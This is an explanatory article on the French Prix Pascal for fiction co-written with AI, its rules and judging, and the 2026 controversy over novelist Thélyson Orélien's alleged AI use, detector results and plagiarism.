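# The Prix Pascal: a French literary prize for novels written with AI

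## French literary prizes and the kinds of AI use in writing

The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA is a French literary prize for unpublished fiction in French that an author has co-written with AI. Three tech entrepreneurs, Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentre, announced it on 21 October 2026 as the first prize for books written with AI, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). On 5 November the British magazine Prospect opposed the prize in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, where Dancey-Downs objected that it would celebrate machine-made novels just as writers were organising against them and publishers were cutting ties with authors accused of using AI.

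The organisers say "co-written" where Prospect says "machine-made", and the difference matters throughout the dispute. Dancey-Downs describes the winner as "written by a large language model", which implies that the person only supplied the instructions. A large language model, or model for short, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral are familiar examples. "Co-written" is looser because it doesn't specify how much each of the two contributors wrote. It could cover a novelist who typed nearly every sentence or one who typed almost none. The press has not settled on a word. Euronews' *Prix Pascal* (2026) kept "co-written" in its headline, though it called the timing "problematic, to say the least".

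### The autumn season and its prizes

The prize came at a bad time, in the middle of the French literary season and with a scandal already under way. French publishers bring out several hundred novels at the end of every summer, an event called the *rentrée littéraire* (Euronews, *La rentrée littéraire, un phénomène uniquement français ?*, 2026). Crippa and Faerber (2026) count 461 for 2026, including translations, in *Il faut démasculiniser la rentrée littéraire*. No reader gets through that many in an autumn, so prize juries do much of the sorting.

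Specialist websites list about 2,000 French literary prizes, according to a study of booksellers in *La Vie des idées* (2023), but only a handful come up in the arguments about AI. The first of the season is the Prix du Roman Fnac, run by the bookselling chain Fnac. A panel of 800 readers and booksellers chooses the winner, and 2026 was the prize's 25th edition, according to Cordier's *Le guide du Prix du Roman Fnac* (2026), published in the chain's own magazine. The Renaudot and the Femina come in November. The Renaudot jury announces its choice alongside the Goncourt, and the Femina has an all-female jury, according to Frenchly's *The Best French Books of 2025*.

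The Goncourt is the most influential French literary prize. In his will, the writer Edmond de Goncourt founded an academy of ten members to choose a promising talent each year, and it awarded its first prize in 1903. The jurors look for the year's most striking work of imaginative prose in French. The author can be of any nationality, and the book need not strictly be a novel. The jurors announce the result at Drouant, a Paris restaurant, and the winner receives 10 euros, according to *Le Prix Goncourt* (Cordier, 2026).

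The Prix Goncourt jurors take two months to choose a winner. In 2026 they published a longlist (*première sélection*) of sixteen titles on 2 September and planned to cut it to eight on 6 October and to four on 27 October (Negre, 2026, *Prix Goncourt 2026*). They announced the four finalists on the 27th (Negre, 2026, *Prix Goncourt*). On 3 November they awarded the prize to Philippe Jaenada for *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel*, an investigation into the murder of a young Breton woman in the late 1950s (Noovo Info, 2026, *Le prix Goncourt 2026 attribué à Philippe Jaenada*).

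All sixteen longlisted books came from publishing houses, four of them from Gallimard. But the Prix Pascal takes manuscripts from people with no publisher. It also asks them to declare how they used an AI model, which a finished book does not record.

The big juries' selections also overlap. Comparing the Goncourt longlist with RTL's *Prix Femina 2026* (2026) shows that it included both Yannick Haenel's *La solitude des professeurs est infinie*, which won the Femina on 4 November, and one of the books it beat, by Emma Marsantes. Thélyson Orélien, the Haitian-Canadian novelist at the centre of the autumn's scandal, won the Fnac prize with his first novel. *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the Goncourt* (Joseph, 2026) reports that the same book was in the running for both the Goncourt and the Goncourt des Lycéens, its offshoot with a jury of school pupils. An accusation against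 a single novel can therefore affect several juries at once.

The Goncourt's 10-euro award is symbolic, and the money comes from sales. Booksellers told the researchers in La Vie des idées that a Goncourt winner sells 100,000 to 200,000 copies in a bad year, 300,000 to 500,000 in a good one, and more in exceptional years. According to Crippa and Faerber, the 2025 winner, Laurent Mauvignier's *La Maison vide*, had sold nearly a million copies by the end of August 2026. Fnac was offering Jaenada's novel from 23 euros in September, and at that price 300,000 copies would bring in 6.9 million euros in retail sales.

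It is too early to say where Jaenada's book will end up in that range. According to Blick's *Le livre-programme de Mélenchon détrône le prix Goncourt* (2026), the book rose from 19th to 2nd place in the French sales chart in the week of 2 to 8 November, and its total sales since August passed 90,000 copies. That total covers more than two months before the award but less than a week after it.

### How a model writes a long text

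A person gives a model a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. A page of prose takes many hundreds of repetitions.

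This has two consequences for anyone trying to write a novel. First, the model usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt gives a different page each time, and somebody has to choose between the versions. Second, each new token depends on the text in the model's input, so the surest way to keep the plot, the narrator's voice or the colour of a character's coat consistent is to include them in that input, as an outline or a set of notes.

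Length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. Current models can process a whole novel at once. They can also run as agents, meaning a program calls the model repeatedly to write an outline, then write each chapter, then check the chapters against the outline. A person can start this whole process with one prompt. Dancey-Downs writes of machines that can "spit out a novel in seconds". A full-length book would take closer to minutes, but she is right that a person can now get one with hardly any work.

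A short prompt leaves nearly everything about a novel open. Each Prix Pascal entry includes a "seed" (*graine*), which states the book's idea in about 4,000 characters, and a manuscript of 300,000 characters, which is 75 times as long. The model fills in whatever the author does not, by continuing with what is likely given the text so far, and the result tends towards the familiar. An author who wants a particular book therefore has to keep stepping in.

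Suppose a writer plans a novel of thirty chapters, each 10,000 characters long. She asks the model for several outlines, keeps one and changes its ending. For each chapter she writes a prompt with the events, the point of view and a few lines in the voice she wants. She asks for two drafts, picks the better one and has the model fix what she dislikes. This gives her ninety chapter texts to read, a total of 900,000 characters, or three times the length of the finished book. She still has to check for contradictions between chapters, such as a dead character reappearing.

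The organisers describe the author's work in much the same way. They write in the Prix Pascal manifesto that, with these tools, the demand for form moves to "conception, direction, choice and rejection". They add that a model's ability to produce a text proves nothing and that they do not reward it. The manifesto describes what they hope to receive, but it is little evidence of how entrants will work, since someone who submits a model's first output unchanged has also used a model to write a novel.

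### A scale of AI use

"The author used AI" can thus mean very different things, and such phrases were common in the autumn's reporting. Dancey-Downs reports that Orélien denied using AI to write his novel but said he had used it for research. According to The Straits Times, his Canadian publisher, Boréal, said on 21 October that it had "confirmed" he used AI in the writing process. That wording could cover anything from correcting spelling to generating whole chapters. A headline in Blick suggests that Jaenada has had to defend his own use of AI since winning the Goncourt. AFP asked in its report on the Prix Pascal when AI-assisted research becomes AI writing.

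The scale below runs from the least AI use to the most. The examples for research and for the whole book come from Dancey-Downs. The four in between are invented.

| Step | What the model does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Research | Answers factual questions | Orélien's use of AI, by his own account in Dancey-Downs |
| 2. Discussing ideas | Suggests or criticises plots, characters and titles | A novelist asks which of two endings is more believable, then writes it alone |
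| 3. Correcting | Fixes spelling, grammar and repeated words | An author who learned French as an adult has a model check the verb endings |
| 4. Rewriting passages | Recasts sentences that the author wrote | An author asks for a sharper version of a flat dialogue and keeps half of the new lines |
| 5. Drafting chapters | Writes new prose from the author's plan | An author supplies a two-page outline of each chapter and edits what comes back |
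| 6. Generating the whole book | Writes everything, with little or no human editing | The novelty books, romances and self-help titles on Amazon that Dancey-Downs describes |

In the first three steps a person writes the book, which is usually called AI-assisted writing. Drafting chapters and generating the whole book normally produce AI-generated text, meaning prose whose sentences come mostly from a model. Rewriting can belong to either category. A novel is still essentially the author's own prose if the model recasts a dozen sentences, but few of the author's sentences may be left if it reworks every page. Prospect's term "machine-made" fits the last two steps. The organisers' term "co-written" doesn't clearly match any step, and much of the quarrel over the prize arises because people have different steps in mind.

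One workable answer to AFP's question is that research becomes writing when the model's sentences enter the book. In practice, a writer can cross that line without setting out to. A writer might ask about the layout of a port in 1958, get back a well-written paragraph and paste it in. A grammar check might also replace a clumsy sentence with a smooth one that the author would never have written.

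The scale also measures only who wrote the sentences, not who had the ideas. A novelist who takes the plot, the characters and the twist from a chatbot and then writes every word herself sits at step 2. Another who has thought about a story for ten years, plans every scene and has a model draft the chapters sits at step 5. Many readers would call the second book more its author's own, and the Prix Pascal manifesto leans that way, since it locates authorship in conception. Others hold that authorship lies in writing the sentences.

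### September to December 2026

- **2 September:** the Académie Goncourt publishes its longlist of sixteen books, Orélien's among them.
- **Early September:** Orélien wins the Prix du Roman Fnac.
- **September to October:** Orélien faces accusations of using AI, and the Goncourt jury drops his novel.
- **Mid-October:** the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, helps launch a charter on ethical AI use and withdraws about a week later.
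- **20 October:** entries open for the Prix Pascal, according to the Prix Pascal home page; the manifesto gives 2 November.
- **21 October:** the founders announce the prize, and Boréal makes its statement on Orélien.
- **27 October:** the Goncourt jury names four finalists.
- **3 November:** Jaenada wins the Goncourt.
- **4 November:** Haenel wins the Femina.
- **5 November:** Prospect publishes its attack on the Prix Pascal.
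- **30 November:** closing date for Prix Pascal entries.
- **1 December:** date on which the French publishers' association planned to present a survey on AI in publishing houses, according to Livres Hebdo's *Assises du livre 2026* (2026).
- **December:** Prix Pascal ceremony, due early in the month on the organisers' home page and in the middle of it in AFP's report.

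## What the Prix Pascal asks for and how it is judged

Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentre launched the Prix Pascal after their proposal for a Goncourt for AI was flatly refused, according to Internazionale's *La letteratura ai tempi dell'ia* (2026), a short item that credits the French daily Le Monde. Philippe Claudel, the president of the Académie Goncourt, wants to change the Goncourt's rules to exclude AI.

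Reporting on the launch, AFP (in The Straits Times) calls the three founders tech entrepreneurs, and Internazionale adds that they are keen on technology, but neither names a company that any of them runs or owns. Readers therefore can't tell whether a founder has money in a business that sells models or writing tools. Such an interest would be worth declaring because one of the five aims in the Prix Pascal manifesto is to bring French literature together with France's AI industry. It would hardly be unusual among literary prizes, though, since Fnac sells the novels that win its prize.

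The project seems to predate the Orélien affair, although the press also presented the prize as a product of it. Jonniaux (2026), in *Après le scandale Goncourt, ce prix veut récompenser le meilleur roman IA*, put the scandal in the headline and dated it to about a month before 22 October. But the newest post on the organisers' blog, number 42, is dated 3 September, the day after Orélien's novel appeared on the Goncourt longlist. Its title is a question about whether a literary critic can recognise a text written by an AI. Unless someone backdated the posts, the organisers were already working on the subject before the scandal brought them attention.

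The organizers named the prize after Blaise Pascal, who built a mechanical calculator in 1642, at nineteen, and later wrote the *Pensées*. On the home page, they quote his remark that the arithmetical machine comes closer to thought than anything animals do, yet gives no reason to credit it with a will, and they ask what becomes of a work when one party wills it and another carries it out. The judging criteria reflect the same distinction by rewarding what the author decided over what the model can execute.

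### The three parts of an entry

Any person or legal entity, including a company, can enter, regardless of nationality or literary experience, as long as the text is unpublished and in French. The complete rules are in a separate document, which the home page and the manifesto summarise, leaving many details unspecified.

An entrant submits a seed, a manuscript and a technical file at the same time, each through its own online form.

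The seed sets out the pitch in about 4,000 characters, or two pages. It can take any form, and the organisers suggest "a word, a sentence, a number", although none of these would fill two pages. They keep the losers' seeds confidential but plan to publish the winner's, with the author's agreement, to contribute to the debate about co-writing. Readers could then compare the seed with the finished book, although they could not tell from the seed alone whether the author or the model had supplied the rest.

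The manuscript is 300,000 characters long, including spaces. A French word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so this comes to around 50,000 words, the length of a short novel. That is 150 pages at the seed's density of 2,000 characters a page, or 200 pages in a printed book with 1,500 characters a page.

The home page doesn't make clear whether 300,000 characters is a target, a minimum or a maximum. It gives only the number in one place, and in its questions and answers it gives the length as "between 300,000 characters", with no second figure. The Swiss news agency ATS, in Blick's *Le Prix Pascal, premier concours de littérature par IA, est lancé* (2026), gives "about 300,000". An author with a finished text of 240,000 characters would need to check the full rules or ask the organisers before entering.

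The manuscript must be a PDF with a title, a back-cover text and either page numbers or a table of contents. It must also be anonymous, so that unknown writers compete on the same terms as established ones.

Entrants declare in the technical file the type of model they used and the agents or the prompt. The organisers allow every large language model and name ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and LLaMA. They say the choice of tool is information for the jury, not grounds for elimination.

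All this depends on the entrant's honesty. Entrants have a reason to exaggerate their use of AI because the jury is looking for new methods, whereas an author competing for the Goncourt would have a reason to hide it. Someone could describe an elaborate system of agents for a book produced with a few ordinary prompts, or enter an old novel written without AI. Asking the ten finalists for their drafts and their exchanges with the model would catch some of this, but neither the home page nor the manifesto mentions any check.

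The organisers also don't specify how much of a novel the model must or may write. Their manifesto describes the works they want as ones "an author would not have written alone", which seems to exclude a novel whose author only used a model to correct the spelling. The upper limit is less clear. In one passage the organisers ask AI itself to produce a text that will help humanity progress, and in another they call AI a tool in the service of an intention. A book generated entirely by a model would probably have trouble impressing this jury, but nothing on the two pages bars it.

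The organisers hope that several editions of the prize will show how much of this kind of writing comes from the machine. They can't learn this from a form that asks for the model and the prompt but not for how much of the text the machine wrote. Two people could declare the same model and very similar prompts, even if one of them had rewritten every page by hand.

### A useful book, made in a new way

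Before the jury applies any criterion, a work entered for the Prix Pascal must be useful, or sound an alarm, or help in an original way to solve one of the ecological, social and ethical challenges that threaten humanity. The organisers argue that models have made wordplay and ingenious devices easy to produce, so a clever procedure with nothing to convey doesn't amount to a work.

How strict this is depends on which sentence of the manifesto an entrant follows. The sentence about threats to humanity suggests a book on a subject such as climate or surveillance. Further down, the organisers ask only that the work leave its reader with something, such as "a new understanding", which nearly any serious novel does. Jaenada's Goncourt winner, a murder investigation, would easily pass the generous reading but struggle under the strict one. Even a well-written comic novel about a divorce might fail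 both.

Works that meet the condition then face two criteria, creativity and new methods.

The organisers define creativity as a form, a voice or a construction that nothing in existing work would have led anyone to expect. Skilful recombination of familiar elements doesn't count. This standard is demanding for any writer and awkward for one working with a model, whose output tends towards the familiar. Anything unexpected will have to come largely from the author's instructions and from what the author discards.

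In their manifesto, the organisers say the highest form of creativity is to undo a convention of the book itself, though they do not require this. They give three examples of conventions: the fixed order of the pages, the stability of the text from one reading to the next, and the separation between writer and reader. A model could help, for example by rewriting a story for each reader or changing it in response to the reader's replies. But such a story would be hard to submit, because entrants must send a PDF of set length with numbered pages or a table of contents, and a PDF reads the same every time.

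To meet the criterion of new methods, the author should have made the work in a way nobody has used before, and the technical file must describe the method precisely enough for another author to adopt and modify it. Having a model draft a novel chapter by chapter from an outline would probably fail, because it is close to the most obvious way to write one with AI. Giving each character a separate agent with access only to what that character knows, and building the scenes from the agents' exchanges, might have a better chance. Even then, the jury would have to guess whether someone had already tried it, because writers who use AI often don't say so.

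The organisers demand a reusable method and promise to publish the winning seed, but they make no such promise about the technical file on the home page. Other authors cannot use the method without that file.

The bigger difficulty is that the home page and the manifesto give different judging criteria. On the home page, the organisers insist that the prize "is not a technology contest" and that the jury judges only the aesthetic, narrative and stylistic quality of the work. In the manifesto, they make the method one of only two criteria and put a test of usefulness before both. If one finalist wrote a beautiful book with an ordinary chatbot and another wrote a decent book with a remarkable system of agents, the first should win according to the home page. Under the manifesto, the jury could defend either choice because the organisers don't say how much weight each criterion carries.

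The two criteria are partly compatible because, in the organisers' account, both concern conception: the form and constraint the author chose and the order they imposed on the material. A new method that leaves visible traces in the book would then count as part of its quality. But a reader can't see every method on the page, and the organisers presumably wouldn't need a technical file if the manuscript were enough.

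### Jacques Attali's condition

Five jurors choose the winner. The home page says they will be writers, critics, publishers, philosophers and journalists. The organisers also promise people who know AI tools "from the inside", though the list doesn't include them as a separate group. A journalist or philosopher may know the tools very well, and at least one juror will need to for the panel to judge whether a method is new.

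The five jurors can tie if they split two, two and one among three books, or if someone abstains. The president then has the casting vote, and the decision can't be appealed.

That gives some weight to the views of the jury's president, Jacques Attali, the economist and essayist who advised President François Mitterrand in the 1980s. Attali agreed to chair the jury on condition that the prize not go to a novel, Internazionale reported on 29 October. Eight days earlier, the founders had told AFP that they wanted an unpublished work of fiction, without mentioning such a limit, and Jonniaux's headline had described the prize as an award for the best AI novel.

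The statements are compatible, but only just. Fiction of 50,000 words can be a set of linked stories, a play, a long fable or an invented government report from 2060. But the line between novels and other fiction is vague, since many novels consist of letters or documents, and the person who drew it has the casting vote. The condition does fit the manifesto, which never uses the words "novel" or "fiction" and says repeatedly that the prize is not for "a book like any other". It is hard on anyone who had already submitted a conventional novel when the news came out. Prospect objected a week later to a celebration of machine-made novels, but it may have been wrong about the genre.

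### The calendar and the reading load

The organisers have given two opening dates, 20 October on the home page and 2 November in the manifesto. The October date is almost certainly correct. The home page shows it beside a button linking to the applications page, and Blick reported that the contest had opened on Tuesday the 20th. By 29 October the organisers had received a great many manuscripts. The manifesto's date is probably left over from an earlier plan.

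A more serious problem is how little time the jury has at the end of the schedule. Entries close on 30 November, according to AFP, but the organisers also plan for the jury to pick ten finalists at the end of November. Taken literally, these dates leave the jury only hours to consider the last entries. The ceremony follows in early or mid-December, depending on the source.

This is a tight schedule for reading. At 250 words a minute, a 50,000-word manuscript takes three hours and twenty minutes to read. A hundred manuscripts would take 333 hours, or 67 hours per juror if the five jurors divided them equally. Reading the ten finalists in full would take every juror another 33 hours. The Goncourt jury, by comparison, spends two months on a longlist of sixteen books.

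The jurors could get around this by reading entries as they arrive, giving up on weak ones after twenty pages, or leaving the first sorting to hired readers or a model. Each would be defensible, and publishers' readers often give up on manuscripts early. But the organisers state that the jury itself picks the ten finalists, and they describe no preliminary round. Books submitted on the last day may not be read in full.

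News of the first edition appears to stop at the end of October. The organisers had promised to name the jurors in early November. As of 5 December 2026, the press does not seem to have reported any juror other than Attali, nor the number of entries, the ten finalists or a winner. If the mid-December date is right, the winner is still to be announced.

### What the winner gets

The organisers promise an award, using the French word *dotation*, which normally means money. They had declared no sum when AFP reported the launch on 21 October, and Blick added only that the reward would be financial. On the prize's home page, the answer to "What does the winner receive?" lists publication and media attention but doesn't mention money. A small sum would be no embarrassment, since the Goncourt's is only symbolic, but a new prize can't count on bringing its winner the sales that the Goncourt does.

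This makes publication the more valuable part of the offer, but the wording on it is also inconsistent. The home page says in one place that the winner "obtains" publication, while elsewhere on the page and in the manifesto the organisers promise only to work towards it. Le Monde's item describes a promise to find a publisher, which suggests that they did not have one in late October. They would be looking for one in the same season in which Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him over AI, although a publisher that took the Pascal winner would know from the start that AI was involved. Any contract will also have to settle who owns a text co-written with AI, a question the organisers themselves think French law does not address.

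### Whether it is the first prize of its kind

The founders told AFP that theirs was the first literary prize for books written with AI. The claim is wrong if it means the first contest open to such writing. The Hoshi Shinichi award, a Japanese prize for short fiction, accepted machine-written entries by 2016. In 2023 a science fiction contest in Jiangsu, China, gave a prize to a story that a professor had generated with AI.

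Neither contest was only for AI writing, though, and both were for short pieces. Jonniaux more carefully calls the Prix Pascal the first literary contest "reserved" for works co-written with AI. The Japanese and Chinese examples don't contradict that claim, but a rival contest much closer to home casts doubt on it.

The Prix Thélyson-Orélien des nouvelles écritures, also new in 2026, is for books written by an AI. Submissions closed on 31 October. The name is satirical, and Orélien has not endorsed the prize, although the organisers have invited him to the ceremony. The main prize is 5,000 dollars plus any donations, and the special mention is worth 1,000 dollars.

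Its organisers expect more books than anyone could read, because an AI writes fast, so they use prediction markets, in which participants bet on which books the human jurors will prefer. The markets determine the ten or so finalists, and the book they rank highest wins the main prize. The jurors read the finalists to the end and award the special mention to their favourite. Entrants to the joke prize know how much money is on offer, which entrants to the Prix Pascal did not know when entries opened.

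It is unclear whether the Prix Pascal or the satirical prize opened first, but the satirical prize closed its entries a month before the Prix Pascal was due to. The founders' safest claim is that theirs may be the first prize reserved for book-length works in French written by a person and a model together, rather than by an AI alone.

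## The authors accused of using AI and what publishers did

Thélyson Orélien, whose name the satirical prize borrowed, was the success story of the French literary season until 21 September 2026. He is a 38-year-old poet who left Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and settled in Quebec. His first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), follows a character who leaves gang-ridden Haiti, crosses several countries and ends up in Canada. The novel draws on his own life, according to *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

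Boréal, a Montreal publisher, published the book in March. Grasset, a major Paris publisher, bought it for the autumn season and released it on 19 August, according to Bock's *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (2026). Grasset promoted its author as "the phenomenon" of the season, and critics, booksellers and juries largely agreed. The novel was on the lists for three of the big autumn prizes, the Goncourt, the Femina and the Médicis.

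AFP reported that the novel had sold in more than twenty countries and that Grasset had reportedly paid 300,000 euros for the French rights. By 21 September readers had bought 31,914 copies, according to Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026). That is excellent for a first novel, but at a royalty of two euros a copy, Grasset needed 150,000 sales to match what it had paid, roughly what a Goncourt winner sells in a bad year.

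### A prize and an accusation on the same day

Fnac gave Orélien its novel prize on Monday 21 September. A jury of 400 booksellers and 400 members of the chain's loyalty scheme had chosen the winner. That morning, Fnac's magazine published an interview with him, Muratore's *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac* (2026), in which he said that literature becomes politically engaged when it refuses to look away.

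The same day, an anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" accused him of having AI write the book. The name plays on *Balance ton porc* ("squeal on your pig"), the French counterpart of #MeToo, and on Anthropic's model Claude. The account relied on Pangram, an American AI detector that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it. According to the post, Pangram had classified the novel as "almost entirely" the work of an AI. The Canadian news agency La Presse Canadienne reported this in L'Écho de Laval's *Boréal défend Thélyson Orélien, accusé d'avoir utilisé l'IA* (2026).

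Dancey-Downs correctly wrote in Prospect that the accusation came on the day of the Fnac prize. AFP's report of Friday 25 September puts the prize on the Monday of that week, La Presse Canadienne puts the post on the same Monday, and Bock gives 21 September for both. Only Murua (2026) differs, loosely dating the start of the controversy to mid-September in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*.

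Boréal answered on the Tuesday, calling the claims very serious and damaging to the author's reputation. It said Orélien had been writing for twenty years, since long before generative AI existed, and had finished a first draft several years earlier. It added that the successive versions of the manuscript recorded his many exchanges with his editor. Grasset condemned what it called denigrating attacks.

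Orélien defended his style in the same statement. He said he came from a Haitian and Caribbean tradition in which images, repetition and rhythm carry a living voice, and that treating such devices as proof of AI had nothing to do with literary criticism. He told the French daily Libération that he was "not sad, but angry", and that he and his two publishers were putting together a file to prove he had written the book. He linked the attacks to racism he said he had faced since coming to France.

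By Wednesday other people had run the novel through other detectors, and the results conflicted. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) describes this disagreement as central to the debate. At that point the case against Orélien consisted of one detector's result, which other detectors did not reproduce, and an anonymous post about it.

### Samuel Fitoussi and the people behind the account

On Friday 25 September, Samuel Fitoussi, an essayist and columnist for the conservative daily Le Figaro, revealed that he was involved in the anonymous account, according to RTL's *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026). He described it as a collective project and did not name the other members. A week later, a young researcher who had co-founded the collective explained his reasons to the magazine Le Grand Continent in Bloj's *Qui se cache vraiment derrière l'affaire Thélyson Orélien ?* (2026).

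Fitoussi's late disclosure hurt his side. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), a digest of the French coverage, reports that he had first appeared in the press as someone unconnected with the account. He misled his audience by discussing the accusation without mentioning that he had helped to make it, which is awkward for someone accusing a novelist of hiding how he works. That doesn't make the accusation false, though, since anyone with a copy of the novel and access to Pangram can repeat the test.

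Pangram's founder, Max Spero, backed the result, but his claim was narrower than the one on X that AI had written the novel "almost entirely". He said the presence of AI in the novel was beyond doubt, but that could mean a model only rewrote some passages. He then added that the software works statistically and that some uncertainty remains, which is hard to reconcile with his first statement.

Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she had suspected AI before she used any detector. She pointed to repeated turns of phrase, a rhythm in threes and a very even style. Orélien says repetition and rhythm are part of his literary inheritance, so those two features fit either explanation. The accusation would look much weaker if prose he wrote before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 had the same features.

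### The plagiarism findings

But some of the old prose was not his. On 23 September the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of an article The Philippine Star had run several days before his column appeared. Radio-Canada, the public broadcaster, found that a novella of his that won an audience prize in 2010 contained phrases from *Le Matin des magiciens*, a 1960 book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier.

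Three weeks later, in a text of 13 October entitled "Ce roman que j'ai écrit" ("This novel that I wrote"), Orélien admitted to plagiarising other writers' work, including *Le Matin des magiciens*, a book he said had greatly impressed him. He called these errors unacceptable and attributed them to his youth; he would have been in his early to mid-twenties at the time. He also argued that a youthful mistake cannot serve as proof against a novel he began in 2017, as Fragasso-Marquis reported in *Utilisation de l'IA* (2026).

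He has a point, since copying a newspaper article in 2013 is not direct evidence of how someone wrote a novel a decade later. Nobody has reported plagiarism in *C'était ça ou mourir* itself. But the findings damaged his credibility when his defence rested mostly on his word. They also made it harder to compare the novel with his earlier writing, because anyone doing so would first have to work out which of the earlier texts were his.

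### The Académie Goncourt removes the novel

Four days later, on 25 September, the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its longlist. It gave two reasons, which AFP quoted in Blick's *L'Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (2026). The first was the plagiarism that had just come to light. The second was the "convergent result" of several analyses by trustworthy researchers and journalists, which showed that the novel was "in all likelihood very largely" the product of an AI.

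The Academy did not say whether either ground alone would have been enough. The plagiarism concerned other texts by the same man, and the Goncourt honours a book, so the AI finding presumably mattered more. AFP was more cautious than the Academy about that finding, reporting that nobody had conclusively established the use of AI and that detection tools were producing different results.

Philippe Claudel, the Academy's president, still maintained that the detectors agreed when he defended the decision on the radio a month later. He said that "everything converged, whatever the detectors" (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the reporting of late September. Claudel may have had different tests in mind, or may have left out detectors he considered unreliable. Either would be reasonable, but readers need the list of tests and scores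 to judge it.

Murua reports that at least one jury member, the novelist and essayist Pascal Bruckner, publicly opposed the removal at the time.

The Academy's statement also uses two different standards. It removed the book as "very largely" the product of an AI, which on the scale of AI use means that a model drafted chapters or generated the whole book. It then said it wanted to send a clear message, especially to the school pupils who award the Goncourt des Lycéens, that it does not endorse texts generated "with the help of AI" in any way. The second phrase could cover a novelist who had a model rework a few flat dialogues. Authors can tell from the statement that a book written mostly by AI is unacceptable, but not whether lesser uses are.

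The Strasbourg Espoir CIC prize suspended the novel. The Estrie book fair in Quebec took away Orélien's title of guest of honour and cancelled his two events. But when he presented the book to several hundred people at Manosque, in the south of France, they applauded him.

### Boréal changes its mind

Boréal's position changed in stages over a month, starting with the full defence of 22 September. On 25 September it suspended promotion of the book for the sake of the author's well-being. It said it could neither confirm nor rule out the allegations, though it still stood by his work.

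Orélien issued his fullest denial on 13 October, in the text in which he admitted the plagiarism. He wrote that no sentence of the book had come from a machine. He said he had begun the novel in 2017 and delivered a first draft in 2019.

Boréal responded the next day, admitting that it had only the author's word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when its team received it. Three weeks earlier, it had publicly stated as fact that he had completed the first draft several years before. It now appears that this claim came from him. The successive versions Boréal had mentioned may well exist, but they could only document the six months or so between the manuscript's arrival and its publication in March.

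That gap matters because the models of 2019 could barely keep a paragraph of French coherent, let alone a novel. A reliably dated file from that year, with a text close to the printed book, would therefore settle most of the dispute in Orélien's favour. If he sent the draft to somebody, there may be an old email with it attached. One would expect to find that kind of evidence in the dossier he promised in September. But on 14 October his own publisher, which was supposed to be helping him compile it, still had only his word.

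Boréal nevertheless kept the novel on sale. It said that allegations of AI use did not justify putting authors under surveillance, and that a publisher's job is to support its writers rather than demand proof from them. It added that readers could decide for themselves how to regard the book. It condemned the plagiarism without reservation.

A week later, on 21 October, Boréal announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish any other book by Orélien. He told Libération that he "didn't want all this" and that he had learned of the decision a few minutes before the statement went out.

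### What Boréal's confirmation rested on

Boréal said that new elements, "confirmed in recent days", "indicate" that AI was used in the process of writing the novel, according to the text that the Swiss agency ATS quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). Boréal therefore inferred the use of AI from the elements it had confirmed, although much of the press reported that it had confirmed the use itself.

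Boréal cited an "in-depth external analysis" that it said pointed to AI in the writing of the book, and traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working documents. *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches* (Bossa, 2026) presents these as separate findings. According to *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026), however, Boréal collected all the working versions of the novel and commissioned the analysis, which revealed the tags. If so, Boréal may have had only one piece of evidence.

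Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its creation date or the program that made it. Tags are short pieces of code attached to a text, normally invisible on the page. AI tools can leave their own tags in text that someone copies or exports from them. These tags are better evidence of AI use than a detector's score, which is based on how the prose reads, because a person can write prose that reads like a model's but wouldn't produce an AI tool's tags just by writing.

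It is hard to establish where a tag came from. If Orélien asked a chatbot about border crossings in Central America and pasted the answer into his notes, the notes could carry a tag even though he wrote every sentence of the novel. A spelling or translation tool with AI built into it might also leave one, as might another person who worked on the file. To conclude from the tags that a model wrote the book, one would have to know which documents carried them, when those documents were created, and whether the tagged passages survive in print. Fabris, in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026), describes the traces as being in the files of the novel itself, which would be worse for Orélien than traces in research notes. Boréal's phrase, "certain working documents", could mean either.

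Still, Boréal deserves some credence. It had access to drafts that no journalist or jury had seen, and it had strong commercial reasons to find nothing, having sold the book widely. The result also embarrassed it, because it had defended its author in public and said only a week earlier that publishers should not demand proof.

Orélien responded to Boréal's statement by saying that he had used AI for "research". Bossa treats this as a completely different version from the one he had given on 13 October. That is too harsh if his words are taken literally, because an author can look things up with a chatbot and still write every sentence. His assurances to Boréal are a bigger problem. According to Boréal, he had said several times that he had never used AI to create the novel. An author who considers research separate from creation could say that honestly, but a publisher dealing with a scandal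 would expect to hear about the research too.

The public evidence therefore makes it likely that AI played some part in the work on this novel, and Orélien agrees that it did. The public evidence on whether a model wrote most of the prose is limited to disputed detector results and an external analysis by someone the quoted passages do not name.

### Where the affair stands

In September, Grasset expressed "absolute trust" in Orélien and admiration for his writing, and it does not seem to have cut ties with him since. Dancey-Downs, writing two weeks after Boréal's announcement, mentions only Boréal as having done so. Boréal's decision not to reprint its own edition does not affect the French one.

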